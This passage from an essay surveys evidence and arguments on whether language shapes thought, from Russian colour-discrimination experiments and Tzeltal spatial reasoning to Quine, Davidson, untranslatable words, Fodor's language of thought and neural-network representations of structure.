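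The effect of the digits is the most informative part of the result because it suggests that the advantage came from the words "goluboy" and "siniy" coming to mind during the task, which rehearsing a number would prevent. If years of speaking Russian had instead permanently sharpened people's vision around the boundary, or replaced one concept of blue with two, rehearsing a number should not temporarily remove the advantage. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* adds that people may call up the words without intending to. The argument assumes that the digits blocked words in particular, which critics of such experiments dispute.

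English speakers also had the distinction. When Winawer and colleagues asked them to sort the twenty shades into light blue and dark blue, they put the boundary in almost the same place as the Russian speakers did. The two groups differed in habit, because ordinary Russian requires speakers to choose between light and dark blue whenever they talk about blue things.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan has proposed a mechanism for effects of this kind. Kapelle and Flecken (2025) explain in *Perceiving colour through a language lens* that, on his account, seeing something green activates the word "green", which activates the features that green things typically share. These features feed back into visual processing, so greens briefly look more alike and less like blues. The effect fades when the word is no longer active, so Lupyan's proposal predicts that language effects will come and go with the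 task. The proposal is also consistent with an experiment by Lupyan and Lewis Forder, in which people distinguished colours across a boundary more accurately just after hearing a colour name.

That flexibility makes the proposal harder to refute, because a missing effect may only mean that the task did not bring the words to mind. The proposal also has difficulty explaining how some people with brain damage can group colours by category but cannot name them, as Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues note in *Categorical Color Perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*. Words may help people form colour categories that they can later use without the words.

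### Attempts to repeat the colour results

*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) did not find the Russian advantage. The first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen with 18 others, using fifteen of the original blues. It ran forty trials for each pair of colours, compared with Winawer and colleagues' four. The second experiment tested Russian speakers in Moscow, who took 567 milliseconds on average to tell apart blues from opposite sides of the boundary and were not significantly slower with nearby pairs on the same side.

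Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the 2007 result came from the colours themselves. People in their first experiment were slower to tell dark blues apart, and dark pairs made up part of the "same side" trials. The Russian speakers in Boston were slow overall, which could have exaggerated the delay. This explanation is plausible for the basic advantage, but it does less to explain why remembering digits removed the advantage and remembering a visual pattern did not. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment. Their study also differed from the original in that their monitor could not produce five of the shades, and nearly all the Russian speakers in Aberdeen had also learned Estonian, Lithuanian or Latvian in early childhood. These Russian speakers switched more sharply from one colour name to the other than the comparison group, so the two groups sorted blues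 differently even though the boundary gave neither an advantage in speed.

*Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) tested far more people: 3,912 speakers of 80 native languages, 16 of which have separate words for lighter and darker blue. In a game, they saw a three-by-three grid of blue tiles with the middle one missing and quickly chose which of two blues completed it. This study also found no effect, as speakers of languages with two words for blue were not significantly faster or more accurate than the others. The game differed from the task used in Boston in 2007, so that result could still be real, but if having two words gave a general advantage, it should have appeared in a sample this large.

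Wakui and colleagues obtained a positive result with the Himba of Namibia, whose language has no word for purple. The Himba word "burou" covers blues and bluish purples, while "serandu" covers reds, pinks and reddish purples. Participants looked for the one square among twelve that differed in colour. The Himba were 47 milliseconds faster when the odd square and the others had different Himba names than when they shared one. British participants, for whom all the pairs probably had different English names, were 16 milliseconds faster on the same trials, so some of the Himba advantage probably came from the particular colours. The Himba were also slower overall, so the objection that Martinovic and colleagues raised could apply here. But among nine people from each group with similar speeds, the advantage was 36 milliseconds for the Himba and 8 for the British.

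Brain recordings have not settled the matter. In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) recorded the brain activity of Greek and English speakers who were watching for a change of shape while the colours also changed. Greek has separate words for light and dark blue, and the Greek speakers' brains responded more strongly to a change between those shades. Participants did not have to attend to colour, so they were unlikely to be consciously naming the colours. Martinovic and colleagues object that such effects are small and that researchers have too much freedom in choosing which electrodes and moments to analyse.

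Kapelle and Flecken reviewed 72 papers on language and colour perception published since 2000. Only 14 of the studies compared speakers of different languages, samples were fairly small on average, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Verbal interference, such as rehearsing words or digits, removed category effects more consistently when people had to remember a colour than when all the colours were in view. The evidence that language influences colour memory is therefore stronger than the evidence that it influences colour perception. However, in one study of people who spoke both Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one, verbal interference in Lithuanian produced a category effect instead of removing it.

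Many languages assign a grammatical gender to every noun, and some psychologists have proposed that this leads speakers to think of objects as more masculine or feminine. *Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (2025) reports experiments in which grammatical gender reliably affected how Czech speakers thought of animals. The evidence for lifeless objects was much weaker and came only from tasks that asked openly about gender.

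### North, left and three toy animals

Colour discrimination may be too basic for language to change much, so some researchers turned to reasoning about space. English and Dutch speakers usually say that a cup is to the left or right of a plate. In Tenejapa, a hillside community in Mexico, speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal often say that it is uphill or downhill of the plate. They use the same words on flat ground, where "uphill" means roughly south.

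The psycholinguist Stephen Levinson and his colleagues tested whether such speakers also remember positions differently. A participant memorised three toy animals in a row on a table, then turned around to face a second table and set the animals out "in the same way as before". If the animals had first faced north, to the participant's right, north was now to the participant's left, so the animals could face north or right but not both. Most Tenejapans kept the compass direction, and most Dutch speakers kept left and right. Levinson's group concluded that the way people habitually talk about space shapes how they reason about it.

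Li and Gleitman objected that the correlation did not show whether the language or the way of thinking came first. People who live on a hillside and know every landmark may find compass directions useful for both thinking and talking. To separate language from surroundings, Li and Gleitman tested only English speakers and varied the landmarks available. Depending on the landmarks, the participants solved the task either as the Dutch had or as the Tenejapans had.

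Levinson, Kita and colleagues replied in *Returning the tables* that this confused two strategies. A person who keeps an animal facing a toy landmark on the table is using the landmark and need not be tracking north. A quarter-turn separates the two strategies, which can look identical after a half-turn.

The task also has two correct answers, because "the same way" could mean either arrangement. In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tenejapans tasks with only one correct answer. They did well when they had to use their own left and right, sometimes better than when they had to use the surroundings. That result is hard to reconcile with the strong version of Whorf's thesis. But in the same year Daniel Haun and colleagues reported that Dutch and Namibian children struggled when told to use the system their community did not favour. A habit can be hard to override without limiting what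 someone can think, and these studies don't show whether the habit began with language.

### From influence to the other two claims

If these effects are real, they support the influence claim. Ünal and Papafragou (2016) distinguish two ways language might have this influence. It may draw attention to some categories over others, or it may give people an additional way to encode what they see. Either would explain why Russian speakers might do better with words available, and neither requires words to replace the visual information.

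The Russian experiment gives a reason to doubt that people compare colours in words. Participants could still match the squares while rehearsing digits, and English speakers could distinguish shades even though they would call them all "blue". A defender of the medium claim can fairly reply that matching colours is not the kind of thinking the claim is about. But then a colour experiment cannot support the claim either, even when a speaker's language affects the result.

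Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, offer a more general argument against the medium claim. People who hear about opening an envelope, a can or an umbrella understand three different actions, although the verb is the same. They conclude that language is sketchy compared with thought, because the words leave out much of what speaker and hearer have in mind. A defender of the claim could answer that people think in longer sentences than they speak, but would then have to explain what picks out the missing details.

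The colour and spatial experiments provide little evidence about the acquisition claim, because people without the relevant words or habits could usually make the distinctions anyway. English speakers could separate light blue from dark, and Tenejapans could use left and right. Testing the claim requires a concept that people without the words seem to lack altogether, and exact number is the leading candidate.

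## Untranslatable words and what they show, from Quine onward

The colour and spatial experiments compared how speakers of different languages behave, while translation lets us compare more directly what they mean. People often treat a word that is hard to translate as a sign that its speakers have a concept others lack. This assumes that some fact makes a translation right or wrong. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no such fact.

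### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes "Lo, a rabbit". She then tests this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other rabbits and different animals, and noting when the speaker agrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine allowed her no other kind of evidence, because he held that meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour reveals.

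A rival translator could translate "gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is part of one, and the speaker's answers fit both translations equally well. Quine concluded that no fact, not even one that is hard to discover, settles whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts.

A translator cannot settle whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to rabbit parts just by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" rules out parts only if the native expression she uses means "is the same as", and a rival can translate it as "is part of the same rabbit as". In 1975 the British philosopher Gareth Evans looked instead at how words combine. If "gavagai" applied to parts, the speaker should agree to "white gavagai" when a brown rabbit has one white foot. The rival can explain a refusal by changing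 the translation of "white" as well, but such changes make his manual, the complete set of his translations, more and more awkward. Quine's defenders question why that awkwardness would make the manual false.

Quine also had a more general argument about whole sentences. Scientists can protect a theory from unwelcome evidence by changing some other assumption, so two theories may fit every possible observation. A translator who has matched all the speaker's reports of what can be observed could still attribute either theory to the speaker. One of the speaker's sentences might then be true under one translation manual and false under the other.

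Chomsky gave the best-known reply in 1968. He pointed out that every science goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem. Once scientists adopt a theory of nature, they take it to settle the facts about trees, but even the whole truth about nature would not decide between the rival translation manuals. This answer depends on Quine's view that the relevant facts are all facts about behaviour. If facts about how a speaker's mind or brain keeps track of rabbits also help to determine what "gavagai" means, they might support one manual over the others.

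In Quine's argument, "gavagai" has too many acceptable translations, so it isn't an untranslatable word. Quine also accepted that translation works in practice. But if two different translation manuals can both fit everything a speaker does, a translation that works doesn't prove that speaker and translator share a concept.

### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Davidson, Quine's former student, considered the opposite possibility, that translation might fail completely. Whorf and others had written as if each language had its own conceptual scheme, a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable scheme.

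Davidson asked what would make an alien activity a language if nobody could translate it. One suggestion is that it organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must also pick out things to arrange. If it picks out events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, it is already much like English.

Another suggestion is that an alien language fits the evidence. Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He then drew on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to give the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. An English speaker can meet this requirement for German only by translating, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson concluded that we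 do not understand truth in a language independently of translation, and so do not understand what a true but untranslatable scheme would be.

Davidson allowed that translation can fail locally. One language may have a word with no match in another, but people can describe the gap only because they can translate most of what surrounds it. An interpreter also has to assume that speakers are right about most things to begin working out what their words mean. When a disagreement remains, Davidson thought that no evidence could force the interpreter to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs. He didn't conclude that all people share one scheme, because he wrote that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

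The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, one of Davidson's targets, replied in the early 1980s that learning a language is different from translating it. A visitor could live among Quine's imaginary speakers, learn to use "gavagai" exactly as they do, and still find no English phrase with the same use. Bilingual people often seem to do this, however their two vocabularies connect in the mind. A defender of Davidson can say that the visitor could teach the word to other English speakers, and English would then be able to translate it, but Kuhn would still be right about English before that change.

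Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend too much on what people can understand. He imagined a community whose members never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of them could use Davidson's reasoning to "prove" that there is nothing they are unable to understand, and would be wrong. Adults may be in the same position relative to cleverer beings. The example makes a wholly alien way of thinking seem possible, but it does not support Whorf, because ability, not language, limits what the members can understand.

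### Three meanings of "untranslatable"

People call a word untranslatable when another language has no single word for it, when no paraphrase fully conveys its meaning, or when outsiders cannot grasp it at all. The usual examples differ in how well they support these claims.

English had no common one-word equivalent for the German "Schadenfreude" until English speakers borrowed it, but "pleasure at someone else's misfortune" loses very little of the meaning. Ancient Greek also had a single word for it, "epichairekakia", which Aristotle used. So "Schadenfreude" shows a gap in English vocabulary more than anything peculiar to Germans.

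Danish "hygge" is hard to paraphrase fully. "Cosy, relaxed ease, usually in company" conveys the main idea, but a newcomer couldn't tell from it whether a particular dinner counts. Portuguese "saudade" is a longing for an absent person, place or time, often mixed with pleasure in remembering. A paraphrase can include that mixture but not the songs and poems that the word brings to mind for many Portuguese speakers. Russian "toska" covers feelings that English speakers describe with several words, including "anguish", "yearning" and "boredom". It is plausible that paraphrasing these three words loses something. How much of the loss is meaning rather than association depends on where one draws the line between a concept and what people associate with it.

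Foreigners learn all four words with the help of explanations in English, so none supports the claim that outsiders cannot grasp them.

### Toska in universal words

The Polish-Australian linguist Anna Wierzbicka has tried to reduce how much meaning is lost in paraphrase. A dictionary that explains "toska" as "melancholy" and "melancholy" as "sadness" soon becomes circular, and it also describes a Russian feeling in English categories. Wierzbicka instead paraphrases using only a small set of meanings that she believes every language can express, such as "I", "someone", "want", "know", "feel", "good" and "because". She began with 14 in 1972, and the list later grew to about 65.

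Her paraphrase of "toska", from 1992, runs roughly as follows:

- someone thinks something like this:
- I want something good to happen
- I don't know what
- I know that it cannot happen
- because of this, this person feels something

The paraphrase distinguishes "toska" from ordinary sadness, which usually follows a bad event, and from yearning for a particular thing, since someone feeling toska doesn't know what is missing. It also uses no English emotion words. If Wierzbicka is right about the list, a translator could put it into Japanese or Yoruba without changing the meaning.

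The phrase "toska po rodine", a longing for one's homeland, is a problem for the third line of Wierzbicka's paraphrase, because homesick people know exactly what they want. Her defenders can give this use a separate paraphrase, but they must then explain why Russians use one word for both. The Russian-American novelist Vladimir Nabokov described "toska" as ranging from great spiritual anguish to something close to boredom. The words "feels something" cover that whole range without describing any of it. Wierzbicka accepts this limit and identifies a feeling by the thoughts that typically go with it, because words cannot directly convey what a feeling is like. But a person could have all the thoughts in the paraphrase and feel only calm resignation.

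Other critics doubt that a universal set of meanings exists. The linguist Nick Riemer argued in 2006 that paraphrases of this kind do not establish one. Quine's problem also applies here on a smaller scale, since someone has to decide that a word in another language means "want" and not something slightly different. Even so, an imperfect paraphrase may teach a foreigner enough to use "toska" correctly most of the time.

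The French philosopher Barbara Cassin finds what is lost the most interesting part of translation. She edited a dictionary of European philosophical terms, published in French in 2004 and in English in 2014 as the *Dictionary of Untranslatables*. For Cassin, an untranslatable word is one that people never finish translating. The English "mind", the German "Geist" and the French "esprit" overlap, but each belongs to its own network of related words and old arguments. The Russian "pravda" can mean truth or justice, so a translator into English has to choose. Wierzbicka would try to state each meaning in shared terms, whereas Cassin doubts that there is a neutral set of concepts behind the words.

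Cassin also rejects the idea that some languages, such as Greek or German, are specially suited to philosophy. She accepts that outsiders can understand these words, since well over a thousand pages of the dictionary are devoted to explaining them. Her examples best support the claim that the meanings of philosophical terms reflect their history. They are weaker evidence about thought in general, because philosophers argue over "mind" within English too.

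### Comparing thousands of languages

Single words make vivid examples, but people choose them because they are unusual. Researchers have since compared vocabularies on a much larger scale.

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, looked for cases in which a language uses one word for two concepts. The Persian word "ænduh" means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one word for both grief and anxiety. This often happens when speakers regard the two concepts as similar. The researchers collected these patterns for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages and worked out which emotions cluster together in each of 20 language families.

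They then scored how well the clusters matched between families, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. When they kept only the comparisons that passed a stricter statistical test, the averages were 0.22 and 0.41. Geographically closer families had somewhat more similar clusters, so the differences are not just noise. Yet nearly all the families separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and calm states from agitated ones.

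The low scores do not show that Persian and Dargwa speakers feel grief differently. English speakers use "bank" for two things they don't confuse, and a language might use one word for grief and regret while its speakers easily tell them apart. The method also has to start from dictionaries that match words across languages under labels such as "anger". Davidson thought any comparison would need this background of successful translation.

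Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured how people use words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For each word, they found up to a hundred of its nearest neighbours and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were equally close to the word's translation. In English, for example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" and "delicate", but the French "beau" is much further from the French words for "colourful" and "delicate". They made the comparison in both directions and averaged the two correlations to get a score, with higher scores meaning more similar use.

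Words for numbers, time and close relatives matched best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" 0.12. These scores look low partly because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average was 0.53. The scores tracked human judgement to some extent, correlating at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the meanings were in 201 pairs of Dutch and English words.

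Thompson and colleagues found that words for concrete things match no better across languages than abstract words do, although they should if words simply label things that everyone perceives. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by speakers of those languages, and found that concrete meanings do vary less than abstract ones. Both studies found that word meanings are more alike in more similar cultures. In Thompson and colleagues' data, culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in how well languages matched.

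That pattern is good evidence that people in different cultures use equivalent words differently, but weaker evidence that they have different concepts. If one society writes about feathers mainly in connection with hats and another in connection with ritual, their words for feathers will have different neighbours although both refer to feathers. Philosophers would say the two societies may have the same concept of a feather but different conceptions of it. Thompson and colleagues also say their results do not rule out universal basic meanings like Wierzbicka's.

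### Counting words for snow

The most famous claim about vocabulary is that the Inuit have a great many words for snow. Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a 'Hoax'* recounts that the anthropologist Franz Boas reported four in the 1880s, and that a 1984 *New York Times* editorial gave the number as a hundred. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum (1991) ridiculed the exaggeration. Counting the words is also difficult in principle, because an Inuit language can express in one word what English expresses in a sentence.

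Khishigsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2025), in *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages*, studied 1,574 dictionaries that translate other languages into English. They measured what share of each dictionary's text was the English word "snow", rather than counting words for snow, and did the same for many other English words. Their method supported 147 of 163 earlier claims about which languages have rich vocabularies for which concepts. Of the 616 languages they compared, Eastern Canadian Inuktitut scored highest for snow, according to Language Log's *Linguistic relativity*. The Inuktitut dictionary includes "kikalukpok", which means noisy walking on hard snow.

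The result for rain was less predictable. Charles Kemp, the study's senior author, says in Grammar Girl's *How can there be hundreds of words for snow* that some of the languages with the most words for rain come from dry places, such as parts of South Africa. People there may talk about rain because they are waiting for it.

Critics point out that dictionaries record the interests of the people who compiled them, some of whom wanted to translate the Bible or open a trade route. The researchers also could not separate definitions from example sentences, which may be why they failed to confirm an earlier claim that Hindi has many words for doctors. The most serious limitation for the question of untranslatable words is that every dictionary translated into English. As Kemp acknowledges, the method can study only concepts with a single English word, so it misses exactly those that English speakers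 would call untranslatable.

### From words to concepts and back

Richard Chenevix Trench, an English clergyman, wrote in the 1850s that it was a fearful thing for a language to have a word for pleasure in other people's misfortunes, because the word proves the feeling exists. But his English readers recognized the feeling at once from his description, so the lack of an English word had not kept the concept from them.

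Ordinary vocabulary has many similar cases. The Estonian word "jalg" covers both the leg and the foot, but Karjus et al. (2021) note that Estonians can specify the foot with a compound that literally means "leg-blade". Arabic has no single word for a nephew, according to Khalilia et al. (2025), but Arabic speakers can identify their nephews and call them "my brother's son" or "my sister's son".

A word may be missing because people seldom need it. Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016), in *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, found that languages with one word for both snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer places. Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues, in *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, found that the concepts people mention most often are the most likely to have words. Speakers also save effort by giving old words new uses. A study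 of 1,995 languages found that new words tended to appear when reusing an old one would cause confusion, according to the Pompeu Fabra University press release *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026).

The lack of a word in a language doesn't by itself show that its speakers lack the concept. That conclusion needs other evidence, such as speakers failing a task that doesn't require them to name anything. English speakers, who don't have separate basic words for light and dark blue, passed such a test when they sorted the two. The same caution applies to a language model, which might represent a category that no human language names.

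A successful paraphrase also doesn't prove that speakers of two languages share a concept. Marshallese, a Pacific language, has the word "jatbo" for the smell of damp clothing. English speakers can understand that phrase immediately by combining their concepts of smell, dampness and clothes, but they may not already have had a single reusable concept of that smell for sorting and remembering things. Locke's comparison of a name to a knot fits this case well, because English speakers have the component concepts but perhaps nothing that keeps them tied together.

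Chinese has a common noun, "tiáowèipǐn", for roughly the ingredients that people use to season food while cooking. English speakers can describe the same category in a phrase, but Rissman, Liu and Lupyan conclude in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* that lacking a word of this kind makes it harder to communicate the category to someone else. This supports the influence claim, since having a word helps, but not the acquisition claim, since a person can form the category without one.

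People who agree on every description of a thing may still think about it differently. People who were born blind know a great deal about what animals look like, and Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Ostarek et al*, suggest that they probably learn much of it from talking to others. A blind woman and a sighted man may therefore both know that zebras have stripes, though only he could recognise one across a field. On a causal account of concepts, both can have the concept of a zebra, but on an ability account they share only part of it, even if they understand each other well.

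## Fodor's language of thought and its critics, from 1975

Quine allowed his translator only behavioural evidence. By the 1970s many psychologists had dropped that restriction and explained behaviour through mental processes such as testing hypotheses and weighing options. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that these explanations made sense only if the mind had a code in which to state the hypotheses and options. This code, Mentalese, resembles Ockham's mental language, but Fodor could use the computer as a model of how it might work.

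Suppose a woman believes that whales are mammals. On Fodor's account, her brain contains a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, and the sentence plays the role of a belief. If she only hoped that whales were mammals, the same sentence would play a different role. When she learns that Moby Dick is a whale, her brain gains a second sentence, and a mechanical process derives a third from the two, that Moby Dick is a mammal. The process responds only to the form of the sentences, not their meaning, just as a computer can follow rules of logic that lead from truths to further truths. The theory therefore offered an explanation of how a physical object can reason.

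Daniel Dennett objected in a review that we might usefully say a chess program thinks "it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program amounts to that sentence. Fodor replied that the program does explicitly represent the positions on the board. A habit of moving the queen early can result from how the program handles those representations, even if no sentence in the program states the habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also did not require explicit representations for beliefs that a person has never considered, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter.

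### The argument from learning

Fodor's argument that Mentalese cannot be a natural language starts from how children learn words:

1. To learn the word "cat", a child has to find out what it applies to.
2. The child does this by forming a hypothesis, such as that "cat" applies to cats, and testing it against what other people say.
3. To form this hypothesis, the child must be able to represent cats.
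4. A child who is still learning the word "cat" cannot yet use it to represent them.
5. So the child must represent cats in some other code.

The same reasoning applies to every word of a first language, so the other code is not the language the child is learning. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote Fodor's further conclusion that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than one they already know.

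Sellars would have rejected the second step, because he thought adults train children to use words before the children understand any rules. But training a child to say "cat" works only if the child can already tell cats from other things. Fodor would take this ability as evidence that the child has an inner symbol for cats, but accounts that treat concepts as abilities don't require such a symbol.

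Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't show that the child's first code consists of sentences. It could consist of images or lists of numbers. An adult who began with a wordless code might also have since switched to English, so the medium claim could still be true of adults. Fodor needed other arguments to deal with these possibilities.

### Productivity and systematicity

A small grammar shows why Fodor thought that the code must have sentences. It has two names, "John" and "Mary", and two rules for building sentences:

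- A name, then "loves", then a name is a sentence.
- A name, then "thinks that", then a sentence is also a sentence.

In a "loves" sentence, the first name stands for the lover and the second for the person loved. The first rule yields four sentences, including "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The second rule can apply to its own results, so it yields eight sentences with one "thinks that", sixteen with two, and so on without limit.

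Thought is productive if people could in principle think endlessly many different thoughts. A brain has room for only a finite number of basic concepts, so productive thought would need rules that can be applied to their own results. Critics reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, and that a theory need not explain an ability that nobody fully uses.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity in a 1988 paper. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A grammar that produces one sentence must also produce the other, because both use the same parts and the same rule. If each thought were an unstructured whole, like an entry in a phrasebook, a person could easily have one without the other. Reasoning shows a similar pattern. Someone who can infer that it is cold from "it is cold and wet" can also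 infer that Mary left from "Mary left and John stayed".

*Explainability Through Systematicity* argues against inferring Mentalese from this by distinguishing the activity of thinking from what people think. The contents of the two thoughts about John and Mary may be related even if the states in a thinker's head share no parts. Content should not be confused with format, but something must still explain why people who can grasp one content can grasp the other. Some philosophers suggest that evolution favoured minds that could keep track of who does what to whom. That might explain why the ability is useful, but not how the brain achieves it.

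A more serious limitation is that English is productive and systematic too. Much of the evidence that people can think both thoughts comes from their ability to say and understand both sentences. The arguments support a code with the structure of a language, which English would already provide for someone who thinks in it.

### Why English might not do

The usual reason for excluding English is that its sentences are poor material for inference. Consider this argument:

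- Feathers are light.
- Nothing light is dark.
- So no feathers are dark.

Each premise is true on a natural reading, but the conclusion is false, because crows have dark feathers. Nobody is misled, because people distinguish the two meanings of "light". A process that responded only to the form of the English words would treat "light" as one term and accept the conclusion.

Gleitman and Papafragou pointed out that language is sketchy, and this causes problems for inference too. A football fan in London knows that if it is raining, the match is off. A friend in Leeds phones and says "It's raining". The fan doesn't conclude that the London match is off, although the words fit a valid pattern of inference. The fan's thought must include a place that neither sentence mentions.

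A defender of the medium claim might reply that people think in fuller sentences than they speak, but the more those sentences differ from ordinary English, the closer they come to Mentalese. The defender could also say that the words carry part of the thought and the thinker's awareness of the situation supplies the rest. This is plausible, but it means that some of the thinking is not in words. Later brain imaging provides separate evidence that people don't do logic in natural language.

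Fodor went on to argue that either thought or language must be compositional, with the meaning of each sentence depending only on its parts and their arrangement. Since English sentences leave so much out, he concluded that thought must be compositional and must come first. Krempel (2019), in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, questions whether compositionality can settle which comes first. The feathers example doesn't depend on that argument, because it requires only that people reason correctly with ambiguous words.

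### Regresses and innate carburettors

If learning a language requires an earlier language, then learning Mentalese would seem to require another one before it, and so on forever. Fodor stopped this regress by holding that Mentalese is innate rather than learned.

A similar problem arises about understanding. If a girl understands "cat" by connecting it with a Mentalese word, she might seem to need a third code to understand the Mentalese word, and so on. The usual answer is that she uses Mentalese without interpreting it. A computer has to translate most programs into machine code, but its circuits respond to machine code directly. This answer stops the regress, but it also helps Fodor's opponents, because if a code can work in the mind without an interpreter, perhaps English can too, once a person has learned it.

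If Mentalese is innate, people never learn concepts like that of a carburettor. Fodor accepted this and argued for it. Suppose a student has to work out from examples what a psychologist means by a made-up word, and the answer is "green or triangular". If learning is hypothesis testing, the student must at some point consider whether the word applies to things that are green or triangular. But a student who can consider this already has the concept, and learns only that the word expresses it. The argument doesn't assume that thought has a language, so anyone who thinks people learn concepts by testing hypotheses has to answer it.

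Fodor used "innate" to mean only "unlearned". He agreed that babies cannot think about carburettors without first having some experience. But he thought this experience triggers the concept rather than supplying evidence for a hypothesis about it. Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for carburettors. This objection makes Fodor's conclusion hard to believe, but it doesn't identify the mistaken step in his argument.

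The American psychologist Susan Carey rejects the premise that people can learn concepts only by testing hypotheses. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she uses the example of exact number. Children who can already recite the list of number words slowly learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean from small groups of objects. They notice that each word stands for one more object than the word before it, and they extend this pattern to the rest of the list. The later number words start as placeholders and acquire their meanings in this way.

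Fodor and the philosopher Georges Rey objected that Carey's account is circular, because it assumes children already have the concepts they are supposed to learn. To extend the pattern, a child apparently has to think that each number is one more than the last, which is most of what there is to learn. Carey's defenders can answer that noticing a pattern in groups of one, two and three objects requires less than a concept of seven, though the two sides still disagree about how much less.

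One can also accept hypothesis testing but deny that a person who has a thought once must already have the concept. A beginner at darts may hit the bullseye once without being able to do it at will. Similarly, the student might stumble on "green or triangular" and gain a reusable concept only by testing it.

If Carey is right about number, some concepts depend on a list of words or other symbols, which would support the acquisition claim. Fodor could accept that hearing a word triggers a concept, but not that the word gives the child something Mentalese could not already express.

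### Networks and the problem of word order

In the 1980s many researchers began to model the mind with neural networks, the kind of program that language models now use. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, with nothing that looks like a sentence. Activity spreads from unit to unit, and the network learns by adjusting the connections.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in 1988 with a dilemma. They accepted that designers could build a network that can represent both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. But designers could just as easily build one that can represent only the first, so the design of networks doesn't explain why human minds can always represent both. If designers add structured symbols to guarantee this ability, the network becomes a way of building Mentalese out of simple units.

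Paul Smolensky, an American cognitive scientist, developed a way for a network to represent structure with nothing but lists of numbers. Let John be the list (1, 2) and Mary the list (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so addition alone loses the order. Smolensky gave each role its own list as well, for example (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the person loved. To bind a name to a role, the network multiplies each number in the name by each number in the role. It then adds the results:

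| Thought | Lover bound to role | Loved person bound to role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two sums differ, and simple arithmetic recovers the names. In the first sum, 4 and −2 average to 1, and 3 and 1 average to 2. These averages, 1 and 2, represent John, the lover. Half the difference within each pair gives 3 and 1, which represent Mary.

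Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's list, (1, 2), is not a part of the first sum. When someone writes "John loves Mary", they also write "John", so a mechanism can respond to that word. They argued that a mechanism cannot respond to John's list in the same way, because the sum does not contain it. But in the same year the philosopher David Chalmers trained a small network to turn the numbers for active sentences into the numbers for passive ones without first extracting the words. Murat Aydede has since suggested that Smolensky's sums are just another physical form Mentalese could take.

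### Replacing activations with formulas

Smolensky proposed his method as a way for people to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and two colleagues, including Smolensky, investigated whether ordinary networks learn something like it by themselves.

The researchers wrote an equation that binds words to roles, adds the results and then stretches or rotates the sum. They adjusted the equation until its output was as close as possible to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with that output and checked whether the network still gave correct answers. In ten small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, the replacement worked at least 99.98 per cent of the time when the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends. It did badly when the equation recorded which letters were present but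 not their positions.

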